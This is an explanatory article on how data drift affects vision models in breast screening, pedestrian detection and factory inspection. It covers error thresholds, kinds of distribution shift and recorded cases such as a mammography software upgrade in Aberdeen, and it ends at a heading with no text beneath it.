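# Data drift and robustness of vision models in healthcare, transport and manufacturing

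## Vision models in hospitals, vehicles and factories

A vision model is a trained neural network that classifies images or locates objects or defects in them. Developers collect images for which they already know the correct answer, rather than writing rules for what a tumour or a pedestrian looks like. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs agree closely enough with those answers. The finished network is a function that maps pixel values to a score.

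Hospitals use vision models to look for disease in X-rays and scans, carmakers use them to detect people in front of a car, and manufacturers use them to find flaws in parts on a production line. In all three settings, a wrong answer can injure someone. Accuracy can fall when the camera, population or weather differs from those in the developers' tests, and someone can also cause errors by deliberately altering an image. How much harm an error causes depends partly on the threshold the operator has set for acting on the model's output, and on who or what catches mistakes afterwards.

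### A mammogram reader

In Germany's breast screening programme, a radiographer takes four X-ray images of each woman, two per breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, which may recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. Some of the recalled women then have a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through this process at 12 sites. Radiologists there could choose to read the images with Vara MG, an AI system sold by the Berlin company Vara.

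The X-ray detector records how much radiation passes through the breast at each point, and software turns those readings into a greyscale image. Preprocessing then converts the image to the network's input format and rejects inputs the network cannot process. Google's mammography system, for example, excludes examinations with missing or extra views, women with implants, and images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

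Both companies' systems start from the same four views. Vara's convolutional networks pass small filters across the image, with early layers responding to edges and spots and later layers to combinations of these. The developers trained and validated the networks on more than 2 million images, and radiologists had outlined findings by hand on over 200,000 of them. Each image gets a score, and another model combines these scores with any from earlier examinations into one number between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious).

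Vara's cancer screening software uses two models, each with its own threshold. One is tuned to miss few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms. If the first model scores an examination as highly unsuspicious, the software tags it "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the second scores it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" shows an alert and marks the region, but only after the radiologist has called the examination unsuspicious. The remaining examinations carry no mark. Vara's engineers set the thresholds on older German screening data so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net.

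Other programmes attach different actions to a similar score. Transpara, a rival product, grades examinations from 1 to 10, and its maker calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each grade, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read grades 1 to 9 and two read grade 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. An earlier German study in the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* set the threshold at 7 instead. The meaning of a grade also changes when the software changes. The Norwegian comparison of versions found 87.1% of screen-detected cancers in grade 10 with the older version of the model and 93.5% with the newer.

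### Errors and the operating threshold

A false negative is a case that the model passes as clear although the disease, person or defect is there. A false positive is an alarm with nothing behind it. Two ratios summarise them:

- Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real cases that the model flags.
- Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives), the share of clear cases that the model leaves alone.

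The operating threshold is the score at which the model's output triggers an action. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity without changing the network, so a sensitivity figure quoted without its specificity gives little information.

When a condition is rare, a small difference in specificity affects many people. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK, 2,001 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The system had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a specificity of 0.943, compared with 0.437 and 0.952 for the first human reader. It therefore flagged about 210 more cancers than the reader, but also about 1,000 more healthy women, which is nearly a fifth more false alarms.

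The sensitivity figure also depends on which cancers are counted. Many of those 2,001 cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds or at the next round, and some may not have been visible on the first image. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers that the original screening had found, the same system's sensitivity was 0.913.

A false negative means that a patient's cancer keeps growing until it is found some other way. A false positive is less serious, but it puts the patient through the anxiety of a recall and sometimes a biopsy. In the German study, the conferences recalled 19,330 women, of whom 2,881 had breast cancer, so more than 16,000 were recalled without having the disease. About four in ten biopsies found no cancer. These figures reflect the whole process, including the radiologists' decisions, so they are not error counts for the model.

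Radiologists and the software each caught cancers that the other had missed. Eisemann and colleagues credit the software's safety net with 204 cancers that the readers had at first passed over. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software had classed as normal. That number is a minimum, since cancers that everyone missed come to light only years later. Radiologists may also check less carefully when they see the normal tag. Where at least one reader used the AI viewer, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations classed as normal; where neither did, they found 25 in 107,164, a noticeably higher rate. The numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the software, so other explanations are possible, but readers did spend 43% less time on examinations with the tag.

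In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for its AI to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. The case for this rests partly on a calculation in the German study, whose second author, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer. The study calculated that the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of ordinary double reading if nobody had read the normal-class examinations, because the safety net added far more cancers than would have been missed without those readers. According to the company, a monitoring system returns a site to full human reading when certain signals leave set limits. The system monitors the site as a whole, so it does not provide a second check for an individual woman whose cancer scored low.

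### A pedestrian detector

A camera behind a car's windscreen takes perhaps 30 pictures a second. An image processor turns the raw sensor readings into a colour picture and adjusts the exposure. This is harder than in an X-ray room because the same camera has to work in low sun, tunnels and rain. The network then outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as pedestrian or cyclist, and a score. It usually produces several boxes for the same person, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and drops those that overlap it. Boxes that score above the threshold go to a tracker, a program that links them from one picture to the next and estimates distance and speed. If the distance divided by the closing speed falls below a set time and the driver has not reacted, the car brakes.

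Specificity is harder to apply to pedestrian detection than to breast cancer screening, where each woman either has cancer or does not. A street scene has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent, so true negatives can't be counted. Engineers usually report false positives per image or per mile, along with the miss rate, which is one minus sensitivity. Errors in single images also matter less than runs of errors. At 50 km/h a car covers about half a metre between one image and the next, so the tracker can make up for one miss, but the car travels 14 metres during a full second of misses.

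A false negative in pedestrian detection can kill the pedestrian. Carmakers cannot simply lower the detection threshold until the model misses no one, because that would produce more false positives. Each false positive makes the car brake hard for no reason, and the driver behind may run into it, injuring people in either car.

In an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking, the driver is in charge and the model is the backup. If the model misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is no worse off than if the car had no such system, unless the driver has come to rely on it. In a self-driving car, nobody is watching the road in the same way, and the backup is usually a second sensor, either radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Its value depends on how engineers combine the two sensors. If the car brakes when either sensor indicates an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles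 but has more false alarms; if it brakes only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses more obstacles. German screening follows the first rule at the reading stage, where one radiologist's suspicion is enough to send a case to a conference that weeds out false alarms, but a car has no time for a similar review before braking.

### A surface-defect inspector

On a line that makes metal parts, a position sensor triggers a camera as each part passes under fixed lamps. Engineers angle the light so that a scratch or crack shows up as a shadow or a glint. Software crops the picture to the part and evens out the brightness, and a neural network returns a score for the whole part or a map of scores across its surface. Some inspection models learn from labelled examples of defects. Others learn only what good parts look like and score how far a new part differs from them, which suits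 factories because defects are scarce. If the score is above a set threshold, an air jet or a pusher removes the part from the line.

Suppose a production line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 10 are defective, and the inspection model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Each day, the model misses about one defective part and rejects about 100 good ones. Scrapping or re-inspecting the good parts costs money but hurts nobody. The harm from the missed part depends on the product. A scratch on a refrigerator door may lead to a complaint, while a crack in a brake disc or surgical implant can injure someone months later.

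Many production lines have a later test, such as a leak test, an ultrasonic scan or a trial run of the finished product. These tests catch a defect the model missed only if it affects what they measure, and a hairline crack may well pass a leak test. Some factories also have a worker recheck rejected parts. This recovers good parts but does not catch false negatives, because the worker never sees the parts the model passed.

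### How many are in use

Of the three sectors, medicine has the best count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives the agency's June 2026 figure as about 1,450. The software firm IntuitionLabs reported 1,614 entries in the list's 4 September update, and *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) also gives a total of over 1,600. About three quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 are for radiology, so most of the list concerns images. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive.

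Authorisation does not show that a device is in use or that it benefits patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found only three devices whose evaluations had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The clearest figure on use in mammography comes from a company, Vara, which says that more than half of the German screening programme runs on its software, with over 250,000 screenings a month.

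The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, announced in December 2023 that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary pledge had fitted automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of the light vehicles they built for the US market in the previous production year. The pledge was about braking for other vehicles, so the figure does not show how many of these systems recognise pedestrians.

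Factories generally need no regulator's permission to install an inspection camera, and there is no comparable list of these cameras. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran and colleagues) analysed the US Census Bureau's 2018 survey of about 850,000 firms and found that fewer than 6% used any of five AI-related technologies, including machine vision. The survey covered all industries and is now eight years old, so present use in manufacturing could be a good deal higher.

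### What a test score assumes

Developers estimate all of these error rates by setting aside images that the network never trained on, running the model on them and counting the mistakes. The result predicts future mistakes only if future images come from the same distribution as the test images, meaning that each kind of image, with its correct answer, is as likely to turn up as before. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical models degrade, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) write that this assumption of classic machine-learning theory "cannot hold in real-world practice". It can fail when a hospital buys a model trained on other hospitals' patients, or when a hospital keeps the same model while its own patients and machines change.

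Kelly and colleagues found that a threshold set on old data did not carry over to new data. They set the threshold of Google's system on data from around 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services from late 2023 without affecting patients' care. After about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team moved the threshold, and the rates in the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%. The old threshold no longer marked the same point on the scale of scores, but the system still seemed able to rank women by risk. The chance that a breast with cancer scored higher than one without was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, although this is a loose check because the new data included only 73 cancers.

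Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It comes from new scanners, different patients or bad weather, none of which is a deliberate attempt to exploit the model's weak points. Some of the new images will be harder for the model and others may be easier. A developer can measure the error rate again on fresh images from the new conditions, and the result will remain valid as long as those conditions last.

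An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing the input. Suppose a model is wrong on one in a million of the possible small variations of a picture. Ordinary camera noise will almost never produce that variation, and a test set will almost certainly not contain it, but an attacker who can search for it needs to find it only once. Guan and colleagues accordingly class adversarial inputs as anomalies in single inputs, separate from shift, their term for changes in whole distributions. Fresh data from the site would not have revealed this weakness to the developer, because the attacker's images do not come from the site's distribution. A model can score 99.9% on an unmanipulated test set and still fail on nearly every picture an attacker has prepared for it.

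## Kinds of distribution shift and how each changes the error rate

A distribution shift can raise a model's error rate, lower it or leave it alone. Statisticians classify shifts by looking at how images and correct answers occur together. Let x be an image and y its label, meaning the correct answer for it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it splits into two factors in either of two ways:

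- P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), which is how often image x turns up, times the probability that y is the right label for it.
- P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y), which is how common class y is, times the probability that a case of that class produces image x.

The main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A model trained mostly on younger patients starts receiving images of older ones.
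- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes rarer but looks as it always did.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes. The same image now has a different right answer.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth kind of shift, in which P(x|y) changes but P(y) does not. Its example is imaging equipment that produces different pictures of the same disease.

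A model's error rate is its chance of being wrong on each image, averaged over the images it receives. Covariate shift changes the mix of images but not the chance of error on any particular one, so the error rate rises if hard images become more common and falls if easy ones do. Concept shift changes the chance of error on a given image.

### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose a hospital runs a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 people. The table shows how the results change if the disease's prevalence, the share of people who have it, falls from 10% to 1% and nothing else changes.

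| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Missed | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy people flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of positive calls that are correct | 67% | 15% |
| All errors | 550 | 505 |

The positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, falls sharply because true positives fall tenfold while false positives rise slightly. The overall error rate improves slightly, from 5.5% to about 5.1%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem, although its radiologists would notice that most alarms had become false.

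If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. Under label shift, the odds of disease given an image change by the same factor as the odds of disease in the population. Here the population odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. A flagged person whose odds of disease were 2:1 now has odds of 2:11, a probability of 15%, as in the table.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. They developed each model on balanced classes, then tested it on sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. As the imbalance grew, the models' probabilities became less accurate, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Correcting for the new class proportions reduced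 errors by 25% on average in the two-class tasks. The correction needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, not new labelled images. But only one of 53 published works using the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as introductory accounts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advise. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, argue that the two are rarely completely fixed. Most diseases vary in severity, and where a disease is rarer, a larger share of cases tend to be borderline and likely to be missed by a test. As prevalence falls, sensitivity therefore falls too, while specificity usually rises.

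In one hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compared infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, a doctor who relied on the hospital study would expect 78% of positive results to be right, when only 50% would be. Pure label shift is therefore a convenient approximation, and a hospital that corrects only for prevalence may still make a large error in its estimate.

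### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. It errs on 1% of the day images and 8% of the night images, so its overall error rate is 1.7%. A delivery firm then uses the detector in vans that do half their driving at night. If the day and night images are otherwise like those in the test, the overall error rate rises to 4.5%, even though the rates for day and night images stay the same.

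The engineers can calculate that figure from the old test by importance weighting. Each old image gets a weight equal to how much more common such images are in the new conditions:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Night images get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and day images 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The expected error in the new conditions is then the weighted average over the old ones:

E_new[error] = E_old[w(x) × error]

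The two sides are equal because P(y|x) is the same in both places, so multiplying by w(x) only replaces the old P(x) with the new one. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the result to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who published it in 2000. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a night image counts for more. Weighting matters most for a model too simple to do well on both kinds of image, because it has to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other.

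The method fails if the old data contain no night images, because the denominator is then zero and no weighting of daytime images can show how the detector performs at night. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) gives the formal condition that the support of the new distribution (the set of images that have some chance of appearing) must lie inside the support of the old one.

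*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends importance weighting to images outside the old support, but does so by adding data from the new conditions. The delivery firm would therefore need to collect labelled night images.

A small overlap is nearly as bad as none, because a few images carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is commonly used to measure this problem and estimates how many equally weighted images would be as informative. The detector's 1,000 test images have an effective sample size of about 360. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been night images, it would be about 40, and one unusual image could change the result substantially. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same effect when the overlap is only a handful of examples.

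This is harder with real images, which differ in more ways than day and night. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates can rise sharply with the number of features, and a mammogram has millions of pixels. Engineers can estimate the weights from a few summary features such as brightness, but the correction then covers only the differences those features capture.

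*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes flattening the importance weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single power does not account for uncertainty about how much correction is right.

### A new X-ray machine

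Acquisition shift is a change in how the image is made, such as a new scanner, a different lens or a lamp at a new angle. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes it by adding a third variable, z, for the patient's real anatomy. The image, x, is an imperfect measurement of z, and a new scanner changes P(x|z) but not the patients or their diseases.

Other sources, including *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), classify new scanners as covariate shift. This is right only if a given pattern of pixels still indicates the same probability of a tumour. If the new machine renders dense tissue more brightly, a bright patch that used to be a tumour three times in ten might now be a tumour once in twenty. P(y|x) has then changed even though the definition of a tumour is the same, and weighting the old images would apply the old probability to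 the new data.

Butler and colleagues make a similar point with a fictional model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. Importance weighting doesn't help, and the right repair is to calibrate the measurements. For an X-ray machine, that would mean adjusting the new images until the same tissue gives the same shade of grey.

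The new images might instead look unlike anything in the old data. It's then hard to tell whether P(y|x) has changed, because there are no similar old images to compare them with. Importance weighting also fails, because it needs the old and new data to overlap. In either case, treating the change caused by a new scanner as covariate shift can lead an engineer to choose the wrong remedy.

### Fog

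Fog also changes P(x|z), where z is now the street instead of the patient's anatomy, but calibration can't fully undo the change. In thick enough fog, a street can look practically the same with or without a pedestrian. Suppose 1,000 such images are indistinguishable and 20 of them contain a pedestrian. Any model has to give the same output for all of them. If it reports no pedestrian, it is wrong on 20 images, and if it reports a pedestrian, it raises 980 false alarms. The lowest possible error rate on these images is therefore 2%, and a carmaker that cares more about missed pedestrians than false alarms would have to accept a much higher one.

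Fog removes some information from the camera image, and no model that uses only the camera can recover the accuracy lost as a result. The rest of the loss occurs because the detector fails to use information that is still in the image, and training on foggy images can reduce it. To reduce the loss from missing information, the car needs another sensor or a lower speed, which lets the camera get a closer view before the car has to react.

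### A new disease and a tighter specification

Whether a new disease counts as covariate shift or label shift depends on what the model predicts. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a disease that appears during a pandemic as an example of covariate shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats a new class as label shift.

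How COVID-19 affects a chest X-ray model built before the pandemic depends on the model's task. If the task is to flag any abnormal lung, the new disease changes what abnormal lungs look like, but the model may still catch many of the cases. If the task is to identify bacterial pneumonia, images that would once have been labelled positive may now be negative, which is concept shift. If the task is to name the disease, the model will be wrong on every COVID-19 case, because it has no such output. The label-shift correction can't fix this, because it multiplies the old share of the class by a factor, and the old share was zero. Hospital records may not identify the early cases either. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international classification until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

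A tightened defect specification is a clearer case of concept shift. Suppose that on the earlier production line, where the model catches 9 of the 10 defective parts a day, the defects are scratches longer than 0.5 mm. The customer then lowers the limit to 0.3 mm. Another 15 parts a day have scratches between the two lengths, and the model passes nearly all of them, as it was trained to do. Its sensitivity falls from 90% to about 36%. The camera, the parts and the model's scores have not changed, so no check on the images alone could detect the problem.

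Castro and colleagues write that this kind of shift has no clear general solution and that people may have to relabel some of the data. The factory has an easier fix if its model measures the length of each scratch, because engineers can then change the limit.

### Mixed shifts, subgroups and speed

Real events often change several factors at once, and Butler and colleagues say that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. The causes can also be hard to tell apart. In the prevalence example, the share of people the model flags falls from 13.5% to about 5.9%. A new scanner that lowers the model's scores could produce the same fall with prevalence still at 10%. The model would then miss at least four in ten people with the disease, even if everyone it flagged had the disease. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns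 that methods for correcting acquisition shift fail when prevalence changes, and that prevalence corrections assume no other shift is present.

Subgroup shift is a change in the shares of groups in the data, such as age groups or types of part. Suppose a detector finds 92% of adult pedestrians and 80% of children. Where one pedestrian in ten is a child, it finds about 91% of pedestrians overall. Near a school, where four in ten are children, it finds about 87%. Neither overall figure shows how poorly the detector does on children, so developers need to test each group separately.

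Regulators' terms do not always match these definitions. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. The paper distinguishes covariate drift, in which P(x) changes, target drift, in which P(y) changes, and concept drift, in which P(y|x) changes. Its definitions do not require the other factor to stay fixed, so one event can belong to more than one type. The paper's example is COVID-19 vaccination, which made the disease rarer and also changed the link between infection and death.

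Two of their classifications could cause confusion. They count some changes in how hospitals assign labels as target drift, although such a change also gives the same image a different label. They also count a change in the model's operating threshold as concept drift. Moving the threshold changes the error rates but not the images or their correct labels, so it is not a distribution shift in the sense used here.

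The group also separates drift by speed. Abrupt drift might appear within days or weeks, for example after a hospital adopts a new diagnostic device, while gradual drift might take 5 to 10 years as the population changes. Abrupt drift is often easier to trace because staff can compare its date with equipment and software records. Gradual drift may do as much total harm without any single month looking unusual.

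### Comparing models under shift

A model that scores well on shifted images may just be more accurate overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. The first has an accuracy of 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

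To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues took 78 ordinary models and fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on the standard test. Effective robustness is how far a model f lies above that curve:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

If the curve predicted 66% for the first model and 78% for the second, their effective robustness would be +9 and −2 points.

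The study covered 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, or on larger datasets. Most robustness techniques gave little or no effective robustness on new, unedited photographs, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. Three of the best models, which used far more training data than the rest, gained 1.1 to 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the curve.

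A technique can move a model above the curve while lowering its accuracy on both tests, so a high ρ does not by itself make a model worth using. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique brings to a given model. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training.

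People had carefully checked the labels on the photographs in these natural-shift tests, so an ideal classifier would lose almost no accuracy between the two tests. On foggy road images, even an ideal classifier might lose accuracy. The curve also requires results from many models tested on the same task, which a hospital comparing two mammography products will not have.

Newer models do better on everyday photographs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), models trained on images together with text took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images. The best reached 87%, against 79% for the best model trained on a large set of unlabeled images. These are raw accuracies, so they do not show how much of the lead is effective robustness.

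### From one severity to the next

Shifts also vary in severity, and a model that works well in light fog may not work well in slightly thicker fog. Li, Hong and colleagues tested this kind of change in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023), using handwritten digits and ten levels of random pixel noise. They trained small networks on clean images and the lightest noise, then picked the ones that did best at level 4. With ordinary training, those networks averaged 77.8% accuracy at level 4, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. A much larger network did better but followed the same pattern, with 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8%.

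Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the ordinarily trained network's reliance on small local details, which work well until noise obscures them. A more robust network relied more on the digit's overall shape. The two were almost equally accurate on clean images, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

Training on severe conditions does not always make a model robust to milder ones. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits also did well at milder noise levels. But when Li and colleagues darkened small photographs and added low-light grain, training on the darkest level made models worse on mildly darkened images and even on the originals. Large-scale pretraining did not guarantee robustness either. After a simple adaptation, CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a huge collection of images and captions, matched networks trained from scratch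 when tested on clean digits, but one version fell more than 40 points behind them at the first noise level.

These tasks are small and artificial, and their exact figures will not transfer to a windscreen camera or a scanner. But they show that a developer cannot safely assume accuracy declines smoothly between the severities in a test set, or beyond the worst of them. Accuracy may not even fall at first. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models that take both images and text, using 19 kinds of image corruption at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

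## Recorded cases of shift in hospitals, on roads and on production lines

Most published measurements of shift come from hospitals, many of them from breast screening. The studies differ in how close they are to real use. In live use, people act on the model's output. In a silent trial, the model runs on new cases as they arrive, but the staff treating the patients never see its output. In a retrospective study, researchers run the model on stored images whose outcomes they already know. Laboratory tests use research datasets, often with models that no hospital has bought.

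### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, used five X-ray machines of the same Hologic model. In a retrospective study, researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 examinations the service had carried out between 2016 and 2019.

Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia caught 97.3% of the cancers that screening had found. Its scores still ranked the women well, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.95. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

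Kheiron then set a new threshold, using Aberdeen examinations with known outcomes. With that threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped partway through the period on four of the five machines. The researchers checked the technical data stored with each image and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machine's software, while Mia itself had not changed. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new software. The first human reader's monthly rate was between 3.8% and 6.9% before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it.

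The software is a convincing cause because engineers upgraded the four machines at different times, whereas a change in the local population would have affected all the machines at once. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept its old software throughout.

Radiologists might not notice such a change. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same upgrade, and says it altered the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the human eye. If sharper images raise every woman's score by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same, but many healthy women who used to score just below the threshold now score above it.

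To remedy this, the researchers set a separate threshold for each software version, about 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new, on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. Together, the two thresholds lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, with a sensitivity of 91.4%. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of the same women and caught 86.1% of the cancers, so Mia still recalled more than twice as many women. The upgraded machines had imaged so few women with cancer that the researchers had to add 35 extra cancer cases to set the second threshold.

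Because of this finding, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its X-ray machines when it tried Mia in live use from February to October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which two people read each woman's images as usual and staff looked again at any case that Mia flagged but the readers had cleared. Among 10,889 women, routine reading found 106 cancers and the extra review found 11 more. Some of the paper's authors work for the companies behind Mia, although the analysis took place in a secure workspace, independently of the vendor.

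Mia flagged 14.6% of the women in the trial, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the system first, but the team lacked the time and the approvals, so it used thresholds from the older data. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the rise could be due to chance or to a software update to the mammography machines before the trial began. The trial also used a newer version of Mia. The trial is good evidence that the system can find extra cancers while the machines stay the same, but a screening service cannot go years without changing its equipment.

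Mackenzie and colleagues measured how much that equipment varies by collecting settings from 498 mammography systems across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems included seven models, with two to seven versions of workstation software in use for each, giving 36 combinations. The five screening centres with Fujifilm machines each used different image processing. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the manufacturer's standard X-ray dose and others up to 150%. In a separate set of 26 Hologic machines that one physics department had followed since 2011, between two and six software versions were in use at the same time. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it could not measure how often these differences affect AI results.

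### Missed cancers on one make of machine

The shift in Aberdeen produced extra alarms, which staff are likely to notice. A shift in the other direction produces fewer alarms and more missed cancers, as Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Their retrospective study covered 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, taken on three makes of machine in 2022 and 2023. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial product that scores each examination from 0 to 100. They first chose a single threshold of 23, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity over the whole sample, and then chose a separate threshold for each machine in the same way.

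| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Flagged, shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity, shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity, shared threshold | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity, separate threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity, separate threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

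At the shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. Someone who looked only at the number of alarms might have concluded that it worked best there. The problem is also hard to see in the overall sensitivity, which was 83.8% across all three machines.

Scores on the Philips machine were lower for everyone. Cancers found by screening had a median score of 28 on the Philips machine, compared with 75 on the Siemens and 74 on the GE. The average Philips score was still about 10 points lower after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors, so differences between the women do not seem to explain the gap. According to an executive of iCAD, which makes the software, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

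This also affects any service that uses the scores to decide whose images to read first. A quarter of the cancers found by screening at the Philips sites scored 16 or lower, while a quarter of all examinations at the Siemens sites scored 21 or higher. A worklist sorted by score would put many healthy women from the Siemens sites ahead of women with cancer from the Philips sites.

The separate threshold recovered only four of the 12 missed cancers. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using the software on certain machines. With only 35 cancers, the Philips sensitivity at the shared threshold could plausibly be between 48% and 81%. The separate thresholds would probably perform slightly worse in practice, because the team tested them on the same examinations it had used to choose them. Human readers caught 33 of the 35 cancers, but that comparison favours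 them, since most cancers were in the sample because human readers had found them.

A machine's manufacturer does not reliably predict whether a vision system will have problems with it. In their retrospective data, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system performed about equally well on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But it recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

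### A kidney model in a silent trial

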